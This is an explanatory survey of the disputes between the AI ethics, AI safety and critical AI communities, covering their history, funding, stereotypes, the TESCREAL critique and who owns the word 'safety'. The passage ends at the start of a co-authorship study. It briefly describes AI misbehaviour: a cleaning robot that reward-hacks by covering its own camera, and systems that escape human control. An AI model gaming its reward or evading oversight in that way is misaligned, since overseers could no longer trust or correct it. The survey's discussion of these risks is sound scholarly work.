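# AI ethics, AI safety and critical AI: where the communities agree, disagree and form alliances

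## The three communities and how the quarrel began

Three communities do most of the organised work on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or could do. Researchers in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency and harm in systems that companies and governments already use. Researchers in AI safety work to keep increasingly capable systems from causing large-scale harm or escaping human control. Critical AI is a looser group of scholars and advocates who treat the technology as a matter of power, labour, ideology and political economy and often doubt the industry's claims for it. Accelerationists, who want faster development and few restrictions, usually oppose all three.

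They have also quarrelled with one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the tension between ethics and safety as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. The outcome shapes which AI risks governments and companies act on.

### AI safety

The worry behind AI safety is much older than today's AI systems. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. Its members included the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a system benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. Yudkowsky, who became the best-known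 voice warning of AI catastrophe, and Legg, a founder of a leading AI company, came from the same small circle, which may be one reason outsiders find it hard to tell the safety community from the industry.

Safety researchers see the problem as one of control. Designers give a system an objective that leaves out most of what people care about, and a capable enough system may become impossible to stop as it pursues that objective. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, name extinction as the field's defining risk. They list forecasting and "value alignment", the attempt to match a system's goals to those of people, as its typical techniques.

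Much of the later quarrel is about two ideas that came to AI safety from philosophy. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It began around Oxford, and its first cause was extreme poverty. Longtermism, now common among the movement's leading thinkers, is the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If ten trillion people may yet live, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation, and few present-day charities can match that. Prospect summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's version as the view that even a small chance of AI destroying those future people makes prevention as urgent as fighting climate change.

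Critics say the probability in this calculation is a guess, and that multiplying even a tiny probability by an enormous population can justify almost anything. They also argue that people who suffer now have claims that merely possible people lack. But a person can fear extinction without accepting the calculation, because they think it could happen to people already alive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the belief that everyone in AI safety is a strong longtermist among the oversimplified stories that persist when the two fields avoid each other.

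Longtermism also brought money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was sceptical at first, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. But in 2016 it made AI risk an official focus, and by Justen's count it has since directed more than $530 million to the cause. (Justen discloses working for an AI journalism centre that takes money from the same grantmaker.) The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that spending by wealthy technology donors created a talent pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

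AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers publish at the general machine-learning conferences and their workshops, and release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, some of it on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog. Many work at the companies that build AI systems. Others work at university centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety.

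### AI ethics

Safety researchers start from the risk of extinction, but Andrus and colleagues find that researchers in fair machine learning, the technical core of AI ethics, start from inequity. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind the score replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend.

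Both could be right, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A will reoffend but only 20 in group B. A score flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so 40% of the people who won't reoffend are flagged. In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, so only 10% of the people who won't reoffend are flagged. As long as the underlying rates differ, no adjustment to an imperfect score can remove this conflict. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, and Andrus and colleagues point out that this choice is a moral judgement.

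AI ethics also considers the social setting of such a score. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's intellectual roots to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. If a hiring program marked down women's applications, a safety researcher would tend to diagnose a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher would look at the employer's past hiring, which the program has learned to repeat, and ask whose interests the objective served.

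The field's two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, originally FAT*) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. FAT* grew out of a workshop series that had run for over four years. In an announcement preserved by ACM FAccT, the organisers of the first meeting, at New York University's law school, said they expected more than 450 people and had chosen 17 papers. Their funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. Several of the best-known ethics researchers also worked for the companies, so the communities can't be neatly divided into one paid by industry and one outside it.

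### Critical AI

Scholars in critical AI share many of these roots but emphasise different questions. A fairness researcher may ask whether a facial-recognition system errs equally often on every group. A critical scholar is more likely to ask who owns it, whom the police will use it on, who labelled the photographs and for what wage, and whether anyone should build it at all. Critical scholars also see talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, as something that itself needs explaining. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang has offered a version of this view, arguing that fears about existential risk from AI are really fears about uncontrolled capitalism.

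Critical AI has no flagship conference. Its researchers publish books and institute reports, and present at FAccT alongside fairness researchers. Two typical institutions are the AI Now Institute, which publishes policy research on concentrated power in the AI industry, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 with money from philanthropic foundations.

Critical AI overlaps with AI ethics. In 2021, Andrus and colleagues observed that fairness researchers were increasingly willing to discuss cases, such as police use of facial recognition, where a better algorithm is not the answer. Justen goes further, arguing that the ethics community has dissolved into a broad left-leaning coalition against AI in its present form, also worried about water, energy and copyright. That may describe the mood on social media, but it fits the ethics conferences less well,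 because researchers there still publish a great deal of technical work on particular systems.

### From 2016 to 2023

The quarrel predates ChatGPT. In a podcast *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, Ariel Conn (2016) recalled watching that summer's four White House symposia on AI and hearing researchers repeatedly insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

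That June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had tried to put the long-term worries on an engineering footing. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and set out five research problems. A household cleaning robot illustrates them:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective mentions vases. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out, a complex environment holds so many kinds of "vase" that nobody could write a penalty for each.
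- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess covers its own camera.
- **Scalable supervision:** its owner cannot check every job, so the robot must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, though never by putting a wet mop into a socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

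Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper gave machine-learning researchers a way to work on safety without first taking a position on superintelligence. Around the same time, the organisers of FAT* were also turning a public worry into a research programme with peer-reviewed papers. The two programmes grew for two or three years with little open hostility between them.

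The next turning point was a fight between Google and its ethics researchers. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others that asked whether language models could be too big. They pointed to the energy cost, to training data too vast to document, and to readers' habit of finding meaning in fluent text that a program assembles from patterns, like a "stochastic parrot". Google's managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the employees' names taken off it. Gebru left in December 2020; she says Google fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021, a few weeks after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and co-author.

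Almost at the same time, a group of senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough. Members of both communities had thus broken with an AI company within a few months, and what they did next helps explain the later distrust. Gebru set up a research institute that does not compete with the companies. The former OpenAI staff founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021, arguing that only a developer at the frontier can do the necessary research and set standards that competitors must match.

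ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the differences public. In 2023 safety organisations published open letters about pausing AI development and the risk of extinction, and Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) featured his article. Ethics researchers objected that speculation was drawing attention away from harm already under way. A new movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", mocked the whole discussion. Its founders described AI as the next step in a cosmic process. Investors such as Marc Andreessen turned this into a plainer argument against regulation, that delay causes deaths and safety rules protect large companies from small ones.

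### Why two camps are too few

Commentators immediately began sorting the participants into groups, and hardly any two agree on what the groups are. Fortune (2023) described at least three extremes by June 2023. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the participants differently that September. In November 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center used its own three groups for *AI Triad*, which brought together one speaker from each. The most recent attempt is eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide that the South African broadcaster took from the news agency AFP that September.

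| Source | Camps | Place of critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, June 2023 | Those warning of doomsday; Andreessen's laissez-faire; Meredith Whittaker's firm opposition | An extreme of its own |
| Schneier on Security, September 2023 | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors (national security and business) | With AI ethics, among the reformers |
| Berkman Klein Center, November 2025 | Accelerationists, safetyists, skeptics | With AI ethics, among the skeptics |
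| eNCA, September 2026 | Doomers, accelerationists, cautious large companies | None |

The Triad's skeptics reject stories that AI will bring salvation or doom, and focus on how it deepens existing inequality. Critical AI fits that description well, and the centre chose Amba Kak, co-leader of AI Now, to speak for it. But the skeptic category is very wide, including both the statistician who wants to repair a lending model and the campaigner who wants to abolish it.

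AFP's reporters sort people mainly by how fast they want AI to develop. That scale leaves out AI ethics and critical AI, because a demand to audit hiring software or pay data workers properly is not a position on speed. The guide places the computer scientist Yann LeCun near the accelerationists because he thinks the existential danger is overblown. Many critical scholars agree with him, so the same rule would place them next to Andreessen, whose views on regulation they detest. This is only one guide, but a newspaper reader in late 2026 would not learn from it that the ethics community exists.

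Observers keep identifying further groups. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some people treat alignment research as a third camp, while others include it in ethics or safety. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power and whose influence has shown mainly in protests and votes against data centres. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as transformative but "normal" in the way electricity was, have many readers but, according to Justen, no tribe.

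Individuals are even harder to place. Gebru worked on measuring bias and, with Mitchell, on "model cards", short documents in which developers report how a model performs. This work is AI ethics by any definition, but she is also a leading critic of the industry's ideology, for which she and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Justen lists Whittaker and AI Now under ethics, while Fortune and the Berkman Klein Center use them as examples of something closer to refusal. Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, now runs Anthropic. AFP calls him a doomer, while people close to Yudkowsky call his company hypocritical. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and was reportedly about to start his own AI laboratory.

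At least one organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, deliberately spans AI safety and AI ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited most of the participants for *Studying People to Study AI* through its conference, because it draws many technical safety researchers one would not meet at FAccT or AIES.

### What people disagree about

Labels say who is arguing. To see what the argument is about, it helps to separate facts, values, methods and power.

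A dispute about facts is one that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether AI systems will escape human control, how soon, and with how much warning. Yudkowsky's expectation that a sufficiently powerful system will wipe out humanity conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's expectation that the dangers will arrive slowly enough for people to change course.

People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against an injustice that is certain today. This is a question of values, and longtermism is one answer to it. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

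The communities use different methods and so disagree about what counts as knowledge. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) found that safety researchers tend to judge a design by whether the system can learn human preferences from behaviour, without the designer saying which values are at stake. Fairness researchers try to turn the standards that institutions already profess into procedures. Engineers object that a call for "justice" gives them nothing to build, and ethics researchers answer that a benchmark score can leave out the harm it is meant to measure.

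Power here means who decides, who gets the money and who gets heard. Schneier on Security treats the whole debate as a contest over control and accountability. *Measuring the Machine* argues more cautiously that financial interests contribute to the divide but are too simple an explanation on their own.

A single position can rest on any of these, so it is hard to infer people's reasons from the position they take. Gebru and Yudkowsky have both opposed the race to build ever-larger language models. Gebru objects to the models' costs and biases and to companies' control over them, while Yudkowsky expects the race to end in extinction.

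Some of the apparent conflict may come from people talking past one another rather than disagreeing. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says this happens easily because many members of the two communities have never seriously engaged with each other. The paper also points out the oddity that ethics researchers believe developers can do something about very hard social problems, while alignment researchers doubt that developers can solve technical problems in their own field.

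This kind of distance partly sustains itself through what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn in 1983 called boundary work, which is how a group defines its field and its legitimate members. Gieryn studied how scientists set themselves apart from non-scientists and noticed that they drew the line in different places depending on whether they wanted to expand their authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find boundary work in the AI quarrel, in disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and which ways of framing a problem deserve funding.

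The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. The term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* noted in 2023. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that many safety researchers would accept a definition of their field as the prevention of harm from AI, but that in practice the community often treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or as outside the field. They want practice to follow the definition. A safety researcher could reply that a field which covers every harm has no focus, and that a narrow workshop is not an insult to the people outside it. Either way, the field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them a government invites as experts on AI safety.

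## How the camps describe one another

A writer who calls safety research a religion, or ethics research a set of pet issues, is also telling readers whom they can ignore. Such descriptions help show how the camps draw boundaries between themselves, but they are a poor guide to what the other side believes.

Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas collected many of the camps' complaints about one another in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural*. They thought the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references and did not name the people who commented on drafts. Readers therefore can't trace every complaint to its source or tell how many people share it. Much of the harsh language comes from essays, interviews and social media, since academic papers in either field rarely attack the other.

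### The two stereotypes

Bristow and colleagues write "Ethics" and "Alignment" with capitals when they mean the stereotypes rather than real people.

| | "Ethics" | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreated workers, environmental damage | Extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
| Root of the problem | Social | Technical |
| Recent excitement about AI | Unjustified hype | Justified |
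| Developers | Have great influence over what AI does and must answer for it | Have some influence, but geopolitics and competition partly decide the outcome |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Acts on them |

Even the usual names for the two sides can offend. Calling work on discrimination "near term" and work on loss of control "long term" suggests that the first group is short-sighted and the second has foresight, although discrimination will be around for a long time and a loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" for only one side is also questionable, since someone whom the police arrest because of a biased system may well consider that a matter of safety.

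Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers put numbers on catastrophe without evidence and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. They describe safety researchers as a closed group, mostly highly educated white men from comfortable backgrounds, that claims to speak for humanity. Some add that elites fear extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them too. Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss the idea of uncontrollable AI with words like "fetish" and "fearmongering" instead of a sound argument. They say that if the danger is real, working only on algorithmic bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. People on both sides say that speaking up has hurt them professionally.

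Some evidence supports the complaint about contempt. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compared that attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

The stereotypes fail because researchers also disagree about open-source models, the AI race between countries and whether anyone can measure intelligence, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. People on both the political left and the right are divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. But both communities doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, want regulation, and fear that flaws built in now will be hard to remove later.

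Bristow and colleagues still find four real differences between the communities: they come from separate academic cultures, and they disagree about how much developers can do, about rogue AI and about values. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to the people who now carry most of the burden. Bristow and colleagues give examples of researchers whose views on hype, regulation and open models don't match what the stereotypes would predict from their view of rogue AI, but they do not measure how common such researchers are.

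The label "doomer" has a similar problem. Prospect used it for the members of OpenAI's board who thought AI could destroy humanity. The word covers both a person who puts the risk at 5% and wants more research and a person who is nearly certain of disaster and wants a worldwide halt. It also suggests resignation, though most of the people it describes are campaigning to prevent catastrophe. Whether it fits someone depends on how likely they think catastrophe is and whether they believe anything can still be done.

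### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres have made the most elaborate case against AI safety as a movement. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, set it out in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the full paper appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters stand for seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they arose:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to remake the species, for instance with far longer lives, higher intelligence or new senses.
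- **Extropianism:** the first organised form of transhumanism, from the late 1980s, with a commitment to perpetual progress.
- **Singularitarianism:** technological change will outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself.
- **Cosmism:** people will merge with machines, and many will upload their minds and live in virtual worlds.
- **Rationalism:** the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better.
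- **Effective altruism and longtermism:** the movement to do the most good, and the concern for the distant future that grew out of it.

The argument starts from the overlap in membership. Torres calls anyone with links to more than one of these ideologies a "TESCREAList" and names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to Torres, they all hope for a technological paradise, with abundance, immortality and trillions of people spread across space. The most direct way there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people or better. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but thinks profit explains only part of the race to build AGI. On this view, doomers and accelerationists want the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

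The next step in the argument is the claimed descent from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Torres classes transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", which leaves improvement to individual choice, and points out that the early transhumanist Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has since repudiated the email, though not fully enough for Torres. In his academic work, he listed the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children as a kind of existential risk. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report that effective altruism's leaders tested a ranking of members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes that the eugenicists'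 racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, and that talk of "safety" helps their builders escape accountability.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that engineers can test a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. They therefore recommend systems with a well-defined scope. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* adds that the companies building AGI don't agree on what it is.

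This last step does not depend on the others. An engineer who has never heard of Huxley could accept it, and someone convinced by the history could still think that general systems are testable. Developers test general models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. A defender of Gebru and Torres would answer that such tests find only the dangers testers thought to look for.

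The historical steps have drawn the most criticism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the term helps outsiders see something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. It isn't unusual for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Torres's definition makes the mistake easy because two links are enough to make someone a TESCREAList, and Torres then treats that person as a believer in the whole vision. Some prominent safety advocates also came to the subject by a different route, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning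 who had spent decades in academic machine learning.

Others call the eugenics argument guilt by association. A danger may exist even if the first people to notice it had repellent opinions. Bristow and colleagues write that a research field can develop in a good direction despite objectionable origins, and that even critics of the TESCREAL ideologies are unsure how many AI developers endorse them. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are describing a movement's values, which do pass from one generation to the next. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does discuss selecting embryos for intelligence. That is evidence about Bostrom, but weak evidence about a doctoral student who looks for security flaws in language models.

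Torres also fears that if the goal is a paradise for trillions, almost any sacrifice of living people could seem worth it. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of all kinds discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on theirs. Sam Bankman-Fried, who made a fortune to give it away and committed an enormous fraud, is the obvious counterexample, though Brennan says the movement universally condemned him. More important, people who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades, so few of them rely on the longtermist calculation. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. Torres's position supports this, because Torres rejects the whole bundle and still favours a moratorium on AI research.

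Fieldwork confirms that effective altruism strongly influenced the young safety field, but that is only one of the seven ideologies in Gebru and Torres's acronym, TESCREAL. Asking safety researchers about each ideology separately would help show whether their views predict what they work on. The acronym would describe the field well if most of them hoped to upload their minds, but it would be the wrong explanation if they shared only a fear of extinction. On eugenics, the field's present practices should count for more than its intellectual ancestry. A recruitment system that routinely penalised people for their IQ would be serious evidence, but one former member's report that such a system was trialled is weak.

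### Non-technical, partisan and in denial

The safety side has described AI ethics more in scattered remarks than in one long argument. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two of the best known. In 2023 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that once everyone is extinct the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that bias and discrimination, risks Gebru had written about, were a less serious threat than digital intelligence replacing humans. Both men were ranking the problems, and neither denied that bias is real, but a researcher who has spent a decade on bias would understandably hear a dismissal.

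One common charge is that ethics work isn't technical. Data that Silva and Oduro collected for another purpose can be used to check this. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine-learning meetings, FAccT and AIES. It identified 4,226 papers as AI ethics and 2,182 as AI safety. Of the ethics papers, 68.5% relied on automated metrics, and about two-thirds appeared at general machine-learning or language-technology conferences, so most of the field is technical by the usual standard. Ethics papers did use other kinds of evidence more often than safety papers. Almost 10% drew on data from participants, compared with 1% of safety papers, and 4.9% audited a system, compared with 0.4%.

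The same count is evidence against the idea that safety researchers work only on extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro find this surprising given the field's public message. However, the sample left out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

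Another charge is partisanship. Bristow and colleagues found that some people on the safety side treat ethics researchers' concerns as one-sided "pet issues" or as arguments about status. A person's politics may lead them to study discrimination, but the decision to study extinction reflects values too, and a choice of topic doesn't make the findings wrong. ProPublica's figures on the reoffending score, for instance, were correct regardless of anyone's politics. The charge would be stronger if findings of bias disappeared when researchers with other politics repeated the analysis, or if ethics researchers ignored errors that hurt groups they disliked.

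The third charge is that ethics researchers and critical scholars are "capability deniers", people who refuse to see what AI can do. Those who make the charge usually cite the phrase "spicy autocorrect", which some of these researchers and scholars used for language models. Safety researchers objected that people who made this joke were ignoring the possibility of building autonomous agents on such models. They were right about that, as companies now sell agents that complete long software tasks on their own.

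But people who sound dismissive may be making different claims. Someone who says that a model cannot write a working program is making a claim that a quick test can disprove. Someone who says that the model writes the program without understanding it accepts the capability and is making a claim about minds. A third person may only be asking a company to publish its tests. The label "denial" fits only the first person, and only if they repeat the claim after seeing the program run. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the safety community's forecasts but consider AI transformative, so they are not in denial in this sense.

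Most ethics work also doesn't depend on AI being weak. Facial recognition that misidentifies Black people can lead to wrongful arrests, but a system that made no errors would be more useful to a police state. The best evidence on who has misjudged AI would be a record of dated predictions, listing what each critic said models could not do and by when. It should include predictions from safety researchers who expected dangerous systems sooner than they came.

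### Critical AI's case against AI ethics

AI ethics also has opponents who share its politics. Critical scholars say a company is "ethics washing" when it adopts principles or sets up advisory boards or ethics teams to look responsible and hold off legislation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term in 2019 to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write. He complained that the expert group, where industry representatives far outnumbered ethicists, had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

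Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) is the best-known general attack. Munn calls ethical principles meaningless, because words like "fairness" are too contested for anyone to apply; isolated, because engineers train and work in places that mostly ignore ethics; and toothless, because companies face no consequences for breaking them. He concludes that the turn to principles is a dangerous distraction that uses up money and people's time. Ethics researchers make much the same complaint about talk of extinction.

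Munn's title is broader than his argument. He attacks codes and guidelines, and one of the alternatives he proposes is more work on accuracy and auditing, which researchers at FAccT have done for years. Other critics target the research itself. Silva and Oduro cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who object that AI ethics inherited from Western philosophy a habit of looking for universal answers to speculative questions. They also cite Andrew Selbst and colleagues on the "traps" that researchers fall into when they misunderstand the social setting of a system. For example, a team might make a bail score fair on paper without learning that judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others.

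Silva and Oduro's classification gives this complaint some support. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 883 were mainly about the fair allocation of things like loans and jobs. Far fewer were mainly about the subjects critical scholars care about most: 58 on labour and data work, 42 on the Global South and 27 on surveillance and policing. The count underestimates how much of this work exists, though, because these scholars often publish in books and institute reports.

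The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in 2020 that critics of "ethics washing" had slid into "ethics bashing", treating all moral reasoning about technology as public relations. An ethics review is more than public relations if it has stopped or changed a profitable product. Google's break with Gebru and Mitchell is evidence for both sides. The company didn't tolerate its ethics researchers' criticism, but researchers doing only public relations would hardly have written a paper that its managers wanted withdrawn.

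### Who owns the word "safety"

Companies can misuse the term "safety" in the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer talks about future catastrophe while resisting effective rules today. Many ethics researchers have nevertheless tried to claim the term, because governments were beginning to put money and authority behind it.

In a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for both present and future dangers, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. That November,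 Lazar helped bring researchers from both communities together for Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe returned to the safety community's founding text in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They matched three of the problems defined by Amodei and colleagues with real cases and asked what each definition left out. In the original paper, an "accident" has to be unintended. If a government orders software to cut off benefits quickly and the software does so, that is not an accident, however many people go hungry. Dobbe developed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report. He trained as a control engineer and used to be a researcher at AI Now, so neither stereotype fits him.

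Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods, which would make the researchers focused on extinction the newcomers to the field. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an account from inside that community, acknowledges that people there use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the term covers more. Some safety researchers agree with the critics. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper told readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety researchers, that equating alignment with safety is mistaken and convenient for AI companies.

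*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for groups to cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination under safety, while a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A hiring program that rejects every woman would be unsafe under the Blueprint but not under the bill. Wang also quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

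Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of "AI safety" would be most useful. They compare one that includes all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, one limited to research on future catastrophes, and one limited to research that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that the catastrophe definition would exclude much of what safety researchers already do, since work on interpretability or robustness concerns today's models and has no special link to extinction. It would also hide the causes that different harms share. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power.

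Even the broad definition doesn't cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what a company owes to someone it has already harmed, because these are not mainly about preventing harm. Critical scholars would find that the definition leaves out their central subject.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker than their argument about research topics. They imagine a broad field that ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than a narrow one, which is nearly true by definition. Real fields rank projects by habit, prestige and funding, and a specialised community may do better at its own problem than a broad one would. They also recommend that companies merge their ethics and safety teams. If companies tried this, comparing the problems their teams caught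 before and after would provide some evidence.

Silva and Oduro ask whom the current definition protects. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. In their safety frameworks, AI companies promise to act when a model becomes too dangerous. Most of these frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. In the conference papers, 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

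Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro set up the count. Their instructions assigned research on social bias to ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of highly capable models, so papers about race were unlikely to be classified as safety. Catastrophic risk on its own did not count as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing a deadly pandemic might not have qualified. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the first problem and also looked at vocabulary in all papers, regardless of category. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

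Silva and Oduro read the gap as a sign of whose lives the field values. It could also be a division of labour, in which safety researchers leave race to colleagues who know more about it. Cases where safety measures themselves cause harm are the best test of the two explanations. Several papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, and all of them present this work as ethics. The division of labour would be working if safety teams read these papers and repaired their filters, but if they did not, Silva and Oduro's explanation would look much stronger.

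## Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

Co-authorship and citations can be counted, so they are a better guide to the distance between the communities than what the most outspoken members say. Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship is by far the largest, and its main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations are between researchers on the same side. There is much less evidence about citations.

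### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller began with everything that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025, except the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest, which were not out yet. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language technology. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they are not peer reviewed and partly because many later appear at conferences.

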